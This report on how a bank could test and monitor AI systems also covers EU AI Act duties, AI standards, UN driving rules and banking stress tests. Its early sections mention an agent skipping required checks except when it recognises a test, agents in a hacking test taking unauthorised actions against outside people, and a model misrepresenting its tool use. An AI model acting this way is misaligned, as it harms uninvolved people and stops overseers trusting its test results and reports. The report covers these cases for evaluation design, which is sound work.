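For the bank, whether an agent recognises a test probably matters more for some faults than for others. An agent that confuses two customers with the same name is likely to do so whether or not it recognises the test, but one that sometimes skips a required check to finish faster might do so less often when the conversation looks like a test.

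### Keeping the test away from real people

Connecting a test to real systems makes it harder to recognise as a test, but this can be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with access to the open internet, the same access an attacker would have. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute reports that no harm resulted, and concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves.

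UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designs them. Others have made similar mistakes. Anthropic describes four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

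The bank should therefore not give its simulator a password or network route to the live payment system. If a wrong setting connected the agent to real accounts, telling it that the accounts were invented would not stop a payment.

Järviniemi and colleagues later rebuilt the incident in simulation and tested several models. Anthropic's newer models took fewer unauthorised actions, but they said more often that they were being tested. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests. They still recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even in real use.

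### Replaying past conversations

Replaying real conversations makes a test realistic without connecting it to live systems. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used automated graders to check the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies was their forecast for the new model. After its release, they ran the same graders on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

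Replay removed most signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones.

The forecasts were useful but imprecise, mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The researchers compared them with forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change gave a better forecast in 9 of the 20 categories. The researchers had fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after the model's release.

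The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and compared the results with those from real use. Since the model was the same, the difference had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live software, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

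Agents that use tools are hard to simulate realistically, because their next step depends on what a database or website returns. In a test with coding agents, another model simulated these responses. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the model simulating the responses could consult the original run, the code, past responses and read-only network services, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

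Replay still leaves out several things the bank needs to know:

- **What the customer does next.** In the main experiments, the new model wrote only one reply. A wrong payment usually takes several, and a customer's recorded "yes" may have answered a question that the new agent never asked. Simulating more turns did not clearly improve OpenAI's forecasts, but few of its categories depend on a customer's confirmation.
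- **New uses and new conditions.** Conversations from before the agent could make payments contain no payments, and those from a year without outages would not show how it handles one.
- **Rare failures.** A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for risks that are rare but severe.

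Access to real conversations is another problem. The provider may have no right to use the bank's conversations, and outside testers usually have none. Williams and colleagues also tried replay on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough outside check of a chatbot, but the bank would learn little about payments from WildChat.

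### Using monitoring to check the simulator

Once the agent is in use, the bank can test the simulator's prediction. It should write down the predicted failure rate before release, so that nobody can adjust it later. If the prediction is 1 wrong payment per 100,000 conversations, the bank can expect 30 in a month of 3 million conversations. If it finds 45, the simulator was probably too optimistic, because the chance of finding at least 45 would be under 1% if the prediction were correct. If it finds 15, the simulator may be too pessimistic, or half the affected customers may not have complained.

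The bank can also run its current agent in the simulator and compare the results with that agent's real record. This check explained OpenAI's 21-fold error. If the bank does this before testing a new agent, it can fix the simulator first.

Each real incident can become a new scenario. Suppose a bank's customer changes the amount of a payment halfway through, and the bank's agent sends the money to the recipient of an earlier payment. The bank copies the trace into the simulator, replaces the names and accounts with invented ones, and runs the conversation 1,000 times. If the failure recurs, the bank can use the scenario to test the provider's fix. If it never recurs, the simulator probably lacks something that contributed to the failure, such as a slow database.

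The bank should also vary the wording and the order of events, or the provider might fix only that one conversation. It should keep some incidents out of the simulator for later checks. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using one set of conversations with people to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it.

Most of this checks the simulator under normal conditions, but stress tests simulate abnormal ones. A real outage would let the bank compare the agent's actual behavior with the simulator's predictions. If lookups failed for an hour, the agent would handle about 4,000 conversations in that time, enough to see whether it retries or gives up as often as predicted. The bank may not be able to run a comparable check on the credit model until the next recession.

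The comparison also stops working when failures are very rare. The table shows what the bank could learn from 30 days of use.

| Predicted failure rate | Failures expected in 30 days | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is three times the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 41% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03 | 91% |

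The bank can partly get around this by counting near misses. In the example, the lookup returns two customers with the same name in about 50 conversations a day. The agent picks the wrong one in 5 of them, and the customer notices in 4 of those 5. The bank can compare each of these numbers with the simulator's, and it can do the same for a rarer failure if the individual steps are common enough to count. This works only for sequences of events the bank already knows about. An unknown failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations would take almost three years on average to appear, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the model.

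## What a standard can require, and what AI standards require now

Nothing described so far obliges the bank to monitor or stress-test its systems. A standard could change that, but only if the bank had to follow it and could not satisfy it with paperwork alone.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most simply, the bank's contract could require the agent's provider to keep traces that follow a named logging standard. A provider that kept none would then be in breach, even if no law required traces.

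To certify an organisation, an outside body examines it against a standard and issues a certificate if it passes. Certification is voluntary, but some buyers deal only with certified suppliers, so a supplier that stops meeting the standard can lose both its certificate and those buyers.

A law can also order companies to follow a particular standard. The EU usually takes a less direct route, with *harmonised standards*:

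1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard that supports the requirements of a law.
2. A technical committee drafts it. For AI, this is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run together.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft in an "enquiry". After revision and usually a final vote, CEN publishes the standard. The prefix changes from prEN (draft) to FprEN (final draft) to EN (published).
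4. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show compliance another way. If suitable standards aren't available, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. These also give a presumption of conformity, and a provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

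Standards bodies charge for most standards, including many that support laws. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones at issue.

### Four kinds of requirement

A standard can tell the bank to use a named tool, perform a function, reach a measured performance or run a management process. For the credit model, the clauses might read like this:

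| Kind | Clause for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Tool | The provider shall run Evidently's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every input once a month and keep the results. |
| Function | The provider shall be able to detect a change in how often similar borrowers default. |
| Performance | If the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the monitoring shall raise an alarm within 600 completed loans on average. False alarms shall be at least 10,000 loans apart on average. |
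| Process | The provider shall set a limit for the error rate, name a person who reviews the results every month, and record that person's decisions. |

Suppose again that defaults double while the applicants look the same as before. The bank runs Evidently every month, and no alarm goes off as its model fails. The bank has fully complied with the tool clause but would not have met the function clause.

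The performance clause is demanding but achievable, because the restarting test described earlier would meet it. An inspector could check compliance without waiting a year for new labels. They could add extra defaults to old loan data with known outcomes, then run the bank's monitoring on the altered data many times.

A performance clause could instead limit the model's error rate to 7%, but this limit would be harder to apply fairly. In a sample of 1,000 loans, a model with a true error rate of 6.5% would exceed the limit by chance about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 7.5% would pass about 30% of the time. The bank could also lower its measured error rate by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid.

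The process clause lets the bank choose a limit of 7% or 20%. It also doesn't stop a reviewer from writing "no action needed" every month without looking at the figures.

| Kind | How easily an outsider can check it | How soon it dates | How far paperwork alone can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Very easily, because logs show whether the tool ran | Within a few years, as tools change or disappear | The tool has to run, but nobody has to act on its results |
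| Function | Fairly easily, by planting a change and seeing whether the bank notices | Slowly | Largely, if the inspector only reads a description |
| Performance | With effort, because it takes data and statistics | Slowly, though a number can become too lenient | Very little, but the bank may pick favourable data |
| Process | Easily for the documents, with difficulty for what people do | Very slowly | Almost entirely |

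Research on regulation helps explain why process requirements are common despite this weakness. In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished rules that apply to a firm's planning, its actions or its results. They argued that planning rules, which they called management-based regulation, make most sense when firms differ too much for one prescribed technology and the regulator cannot easily measure results. The bank's agent fits this description well because most of its conversations are unlabeled. The credit model fits it less well because its results can be measured, though late.

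Planning rules can work. Lori Bennear's 2007 study covered about 31,000 US manufacturing plants. Some were in states that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. Toxic releases fell more at the plants that had to plan. The plants reported their own releases, however, so part of the difference could come from how they reported rather than what they released. In a less encouraging 2009 study of Australian mining, Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found that mines within the same company could differ greatly in how well they carried out its safety systems, and that distrust between workers and managers was an important reason.

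Performance rules have also failed. In the early 1990s, New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code that let builders choose their own methods as long as the building performed. Many new houses then leaked and rotted. Peter May, who studied the case in 2003, blamed weak accountability for results. A leak may appear years after an inspector approves a house, just as a borrower may default long after a bank approves a loan. A performance clause for lending would therefore need an early check, such as the test with planted defaults.

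### What the EU AI Act asks of the bank

Suppose the bank lends in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), so the credit model is high-risk. The customer-service agent probably is not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering questions or making payments. The agent would become high-risk if the bank let it assess loan applicants.

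*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's wording as revised in July 2026. Four of the Act's articles matter most for monitoring and testing.

**Article 9** requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system before it goes into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The bank's 7% limit would count if the bank had set it before the test, but another lender could choose 12% and argue that this suited its system's purpose. Article 9 is therefore a process requirement that includes a performance requirement but doesn't specify the number.

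Article 9 also does not mention adverse economic conditions. The bank could test its model on ordinary loans, find an error rate of 4% and pass, without checking how a recession would affect that rate. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life and to be as resilient as possible to faults in its surroundings. A supervisor could argue that a credit model's life includes recessions, but the bank could reply that a recession is not a fault.

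**Article 12** is a function requirement. The system must be technically able to record events automatically so that the provider and the deployer can monitor it. Other articles require each of them to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the credit model, because the bank could delete the record of what the model predicted and why before the loan's label arrived. Each company has to keep only its own logs, so the evidence stays split between them.

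**Article 26** requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The provider's instructions therefore largely determine what a deployer has to monitor. The bank built its own credit model, so it would be following its own instructions.

**Article 72** covers *post-market monitoring*, the EU's term for a provider's collection and review of experience with a system in use. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout the system's lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan. Article 72 thus requires both a function and a process, but it sets no method, interval or maximum detection delay.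 A bank could claim to comply whether it compared predictions with outcomes every day or once a year.

Under the AI Act, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets its monitoring duty as a deployer and most of its duty as a provider to run a quality management system. It must still meet the Act's provider requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents, though it may build these into systems it already runs. It also assesses its own credit model before use, because the Act requires no outside assessor for credit scoring.

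The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the bank's 7% limit mainly protects the bank from losses on defaults. A loan that somebody cannot repay may also harm the borrower, but the clearest harm to an applicant is an unjustified refusal, perhaps because of where the person lives. The bank does not learn whether someone it refused would have repaid, so it could monitor its error rate carefully and learn little about the harm the Act is meant to prevent. To measure that harm, it would need something like the random lending described earlier, or at least a comparison of refusal rates between groups.

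### When each duty starts

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, partly because standards were late. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 72.

| Duty | Place in the Act | Starting date for credit models |
|---|---|---|
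| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Ability to log events (Article 12) | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping of logs by the provider (Article 19) | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and keeping of logs by the deployer (Article 26) | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring by the provider (Article 72) | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |

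For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the postponed sections start on 2 August 2028.

Published guides differ on the last row. In the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the entry *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for post-market monitoring. Another entry in the tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the Omnibus as bringing the duty forward for AI in products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 for the requirements on listed uses such as credit scoring, and has no separate entry for the start of monitoring.

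The tracker's formal date is correct, but the duty probably doesn't apply to any credit model yet. Article 72 covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections. The provider must also monitor compliance with Section 2, which doesn't apply until December 2027.

Article 111 supports the same conclusion. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was in use before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The most natural reading is that the date for a credit model is 2 December 2027. A model that goes into service before then would be exempt from the Act, including Article 72, until the bank significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. No court has ruled on any of this.

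Under the exemption, a bank avoids the Act's monitoring duty if it leaves its old credit model unchanged, even though an old model is more likely to have become outdated. If the bank redesigns the model, it takes on every duty in the table. It is unclear whether yearly retraining on new loans counts as a significant change in design. Banking rules apply to the old model whether or not the Act's duties do.

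### The template for monitoring plans

The original Act would have made monitoring plans more uniform. It required the Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the plan and a list of what the plan must contain (old wording reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*). The Omnibus replaced this with a requirement to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

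Providers must still write a plan, but using the template is voluntary, according to recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation. The stated reason is to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation, which is reasonable because a credit model and a medical scanner need different plans. But the new wording allows a plan to omit details that a binding list of contents could have required, such as how long labels take to arrive and how large a change the monitoring can detect. The guidance is also due only three months before the main duties begin, so a bank that waits for it will have little time to build its monitoring.

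### The European standards

The draft prEN 18228 is the standard closest to Article 9. The sample in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows that it is a process standard for providers. They must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One clause covers testing, with parts on test plans, tests in real-world conditions, and test monitoring and reporting. Another covers how providers collect information, review it and decide what to do, both before and after release. The bank would put its 7% limit and its test plan into a "risk management file". An assessor could check that they were there, but the bank would still judge whether 7% was a good limit.

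The draft defines a vulnerable group partly by circumstances that may be temporary, such as financial distress and job loss. In the recession scenario, the credit model was wrong most often about unemployed borrowers, so the bank would have a reason to examine them separately.

The draft also ties "state of the art" to generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. This keeps the standard from becoming outdated quickly and spares small firms from following every new paper. It could also let weak practices continue. If most lenders use the population stability index with an alarm at 0.2, a bank could present that as good practice, even though the index cannot detect a change that affects only defaults.

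The draft for logging, prEN 18229-1, is mostly a function standard. Under CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a system "shall be designed and implemented with the technical capability to automatically record events". These events can include changes in prediction accuracy, data quality and security. An expected change that doesn't happen, such as a missed monthly data update, also counts. The logs should make it possible to verify that the system in use matches the version the provider released, so they would show if a software update had restored an old version of the credit model.

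The draft is more specific than the Act about how long to keep logs. If the provider finds that a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, it must keep the logs long enough for somebody to identify the harm and trace it to its cause. For a lender, that could mean several years instead of six months.

Both drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, about 15 months after the due date in their listings. CEN planned to publish the risk management standard on 30 March 2027 and the logging standard on 30 May 2027, eight and six months before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The Commission would still have to assess and cite them. Another 15-month delay would push both past the start of those duties, and providers would then have to show compliance without them unless the Commission wrote common specifications.

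The third standard, EN 18286, is already published and covers quality management systems for the AI Act. It is also a process standard. The logging draft relies on it and on the risk management draft, so a provider cannot apply the logging standard alone. EN 18286 matters less for the bank than for most providers, because complying with financial law already meets most of the bank's quality management duty.

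Publication alone does not give EN 18286 legal effect, and its effect would be uncertain even after citation in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, such as Articles 9 and 12, but quality management is in Section 3. The Omnibus added a sentence to Article 40 that also refers to a presumption of conformity with Section 3, but only in the context of standards for AI in regulated products. Article 72, which covers post-market monitoring, is in neither section, so on this wording no standard could give the bank a presumption that its monitoring is adequate.

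### ISO, NIST and the US government

Outside the EU's system, the best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It is a process standard that an organisation can be certified against. The organisation has to decide what it will monitor, how and when, and then evaluate the results. An annex lists controls, including performance monitoring and event logs for systems in use, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI systems, not the quality of any one system, so the agent's provider could hold a valid certificate even if its agent sent money to the wrong people.

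The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing. Its Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems and builds on ISO's general software testing standards. The European risk management draft takes its definitions of "testing" and "test plan" from those standards too. The general standards cover how to plan, carry out and document tests, so the 42119 series belongs mainly with the process requirements, and the organisation decides what result is good enough.

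In 2025, NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" of a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A zero draft is a text that NIST offers to standards organisations as a starting point. The outline proposes a general framework for choosing the aims and methods of an evaluation. It is closest to a process requirement, but it is not binding.

The US federal government has gone further for its own systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. An agency must test a system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency cannot see the supplier's model or data, it must test another way, such as by querying the system and examining the outputs. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep testing it and have people review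 it periodically where feasible. Monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data and its context.

These are mostly function requirements. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not apply to private companies such as the bank, but if an agency used a similar model to decide on government loans, the model would probably count as high-impact.

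| Text | Main kind of requirement | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Process, with a performance threshold that the provider sets | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Function | The same providers |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Function | Deployers of high-risk systems, from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Function and process | Providers of high-risk systems, formally since August 2026 |
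| prEN 18228 | Process | Nobody, as it is a draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Function | Nobody, as it is a draft |
| EN 18286 | Process | Organisations that choose it or accept it in a contract |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Organisations that want a certificate or accept it in a contract |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Process | Organisations that choose it or accept it in a contract |
| NIST outline | Process | Nobody |
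| M-25-21 | Function | US federal agencies |

The freely available parts of these texts do not name any monitoring or testing tool or require simulation. The risk management draft mentions a "simulated environment" only to define testing in real-world conditions, which takes place outside one. By contrast, the UN's regulation on automated driving addresses evidence from simulators.

A clause can make simulation necessary without mentioning it. Suppose a standard required the agent's provider to show, before release, that fewer than 1 conversation in 100,000 ends in a wrong payment. The provider would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, and could hardly get them without simulated customers. None of the openly readable texts sets such a rate, or limits how long monitoring may take to detect a fault or how many false alarms it may raise.

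## Existing requirements in driving, banking and emissions control

Some older regimes do set numbers of this kind. Banking supervisors specify how often a model of trading losses may be wrong in a year, and US environmental rules specify how far a smokestack monitor may differ from a reference measurement. The UN's new rules on automated driving set no such numbers, but their requirements for when a manufacturer may rely on a simulator go much further than those in the AI standards.

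### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide regulation for fully driverless systems, in two texts, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

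Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said in June that entry into force would take roughly one month, and other outlets repeated this estimate.

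The global regulation has no such date, because it binds nobody until a country writes it into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says each country is expected to start its own process and to notify WP.29 if it cannot adopt the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the US almost certainly will not adopt it.

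Both texts require a *safety management system*, meaning a manufacturer's procedures and responsibilities for managing safety from design until the last car is taken out of use. Internal and external auditors review it periodically. This is a process requirement, much like those in ISO/IEC 42001.

The *safety case* is more specific to the product. It is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. Here is one invented claim for a car and one for the bank's agent:

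| Part | Automated car | The bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car does not hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles | Fewer than 1 conversation in 100,000 ends in a payment to the wrong person |
| Argument | It slows down wherever parked vehicles block its view, so it can always stop in time | The customer sees the recipient's name and has to confirm it before any money moves |
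| Evidence | Simulated runs, track tests with dummies, road data | 300,000 simulated conversations without a failure, payment records |

An assessor can accept the evidence and still reject the argument. For example, if a fifth of customers confirm without reading, the argument for the agent is weak no matter how many simulated conversations went well.

The regulations don't specify how good the evidence has to be. The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and the driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human benchmark, and would not presume that any approach is better than another. The American consumer organisation Consumer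 Reports (2026) and the car industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) disagree about much in the draft, but both object that nobody has defined how to measure equivalence with a human driver.

### Checking the driving simulator

Manufacturers may combine simulation, track tests and road tests, but they must show that the simulator is credible for the claim it supports. The authority then judges whether the test environment is suitable, and it can ask for a demonstration, an audit or more tests.

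An EU regulation from 2022, available on EUR-Lex, already contains criteria for assessing results from virtual tools. It names five properties of a credible simulator:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can represent, and what it leaves out.
- **Accuracy:** how closely it reproduces real measurements.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need, and how the company manages its use.
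- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits this system and these driving conditions.

The fourth property helps explain why the Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the simulation rules in the UN texts extremely prescriptive. The Alliance objects that the rules cover even the qualifications of individual employees, and it wants authorities to look at the simulator's outputs instead. Comparing outputs with reality is the stronger test, but a manufacturer can do this only for situations it has also tried on a track or road, and it uses the simulator mostly for other situations. For those, an assessor has little evidence beyond how the engineers built the simulator and how competent they were.

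The industry's other objection, that the text has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, is harder to answer. Without one, a manufacturer cannot tell when it has tested enough, and two authorities could judge the same simulator differently. The same dispute has come up over proposals to let simulation replace physical tests in other UN vehicle rules. A workshop summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these rules, lists credibility levels, safety margins and assessors' qualifications among the unresolved issues.

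### Reports from the road

After release, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report what they find. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle also needs a protected data recorder, which gives investigators a record similar to the bank agent's trace.

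The reporting threshold is contentious. In the draft, an injury counted if somebody sought medical attention, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out might include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Damage counted if the vehicle needed towing, although a minor knock to a sensor can immobilise an automated car. As with any alarm, setting the threshold too low produces more reports than the authority can handle.

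Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report miles driven as well as crashes, which would supply the denominator that incident reports otherwise lack.

Reporting rules also depend on companies being honest. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under an existing US reporting order left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. The authorities found out because there was video, which is an argument for recorders whose data the authority can obtain itself.

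Crashes are too rare to show quickly that a fleet is getting worse, so the European Commission is studying earlier warning signs. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Such indicators serve the same purpose as the bank's count of near misses.

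The UN rules have no track record yet, and their drafters are still correcting them. The UK has found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Japan wants to consider separate provisions for cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a car crashed. A guidance document will explain the credibility framework and the reporting thresholds, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) puts its possible adoption in March 2027, after the regulation is likely to take effect.

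### The Basel check on trading models

Banks use *value at risk* models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading positions. A 99% one-day model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a simple check in which the bank counts the days when its actual loss was larger than that day's estimate. These days are called *exceptions*.

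Over 250 trading days, a correct model should have about 2.5 exceptions. The last two columns are calculated from the binomial distribution, assuming exceptions are independent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if losses exceed the estimate twice as often as they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3% |

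A correct model leaves the green zone in about one year in nine, while a model that is wrong twice as often as it should be stays green in almost half of years. The Committee knew this and made the consequences gradual. Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its estimated loss by at least 3 to get its required capital. The multiplier rose in steps from 3.4 to 3.85 in the yellow zone and was 4 in the red zone. Supervisors could make allowances in the yellow zone but normally presumed that a red result meant a faulty model. The later Basel standard keeps the same zones but uses smaller multipliers.

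The bank does the counting itself, but it has little room to dispute the result because its profit or loss is known the next day and comes from accounts that auditors and supervisors also examine.

The check did detect trouble in the financial crisis. The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007, far into the red zone. But by then the bank already held the mortgage securities that caused the losses. The check also ignores the size of exceptions, so a loss $1 above the estimate counts as much as one $1 billion above it.

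Banks can also avoid exceptions by overstating their risk. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found in 2008 that Canada's largest banks had only 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when correct 99% models would have had about 74. A bank that overstates its risk must hold some extra capital, but it avoids scrutiny from its supervisor. Always overestimating risk is safer than always underestimating it, but it gives managers little information about when risk has increased.

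In the spring of 2020, exceptions multiplied as markets fell. Supervisors in the UK and the euro area softened the capital increases that would have followed, on the grounds that the exceptions were due more to unusual volatility than to bad models. That was probably sensible, since raising capital requirements in a panic can make the panic worse. But it also weakened the consequences of exceptions in the conditions the models were supposed to cover.

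### Bank stress tests since 2009

The Basel check covers past days. In early 2009, US authorities instead tested the 19 largest American bank groups against a possible future recession, with unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010. Ten of the banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The authorities published each bank's results, and the government promised to supply any capital that investors would not. Confidence in the banks recovered, though it is hard to separate the effect of the test from that of the government's promise.

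Europe's early tests went badly:

- **July 2010:** Only 7 of 91 banks failed, and the combined shortfall was €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later, losses in the Irish banking system forced the country to ask for an international rescue. The test had applied losses on government bonds only to those that banks held for trading, which was a small part of the total.
- **July 2011:** The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably. By October it needed rescuing, because other institutions had stopped lending to it. The test measured capital and left out the risk that a bank runs out of cash.

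In both years the banks could meet the limit because the test left out what was about to go wrong. Something similar happened in the United States in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors fled. The bank had grown so fast that it was not due for its first supervisory stress test until 2024. Even if it had taken part earlier, the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 would not have tested it against rising rates, because they assumed that rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession.

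Critics have long said that repeating similar scenarios encourages banks to game the tests. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the Federal Reserve's 2013 stress test were almost perfectly correlated with those in its 2014 test, so a bank could largely predict its next result from its last one.

A bank could use this to improve its test result by taking a risk that isn't in the scenario. For example, a hypothetical bank has $10 billion in unsecured loans, which lose 12% in the supervisor's usual recession, and $10 billion in long-term bonds, which gain 5% because interest rates fall. Its loss in the test is $700 million. If it moves $4 billion from loans into bonds, the loss shrinks to $20 million. But if rates rise and bonds lose 15%, the bank loses $2.1 billion on them instead of $1.5 billion.

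An older example shows the risk of fixed tests. From 2002, a US regulator applied a published stress test to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) showed that the regulator left the test's estimates of mortgage defaults unchanged for years while lending standards fell. The companies kept meeting the test's requirement until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008.

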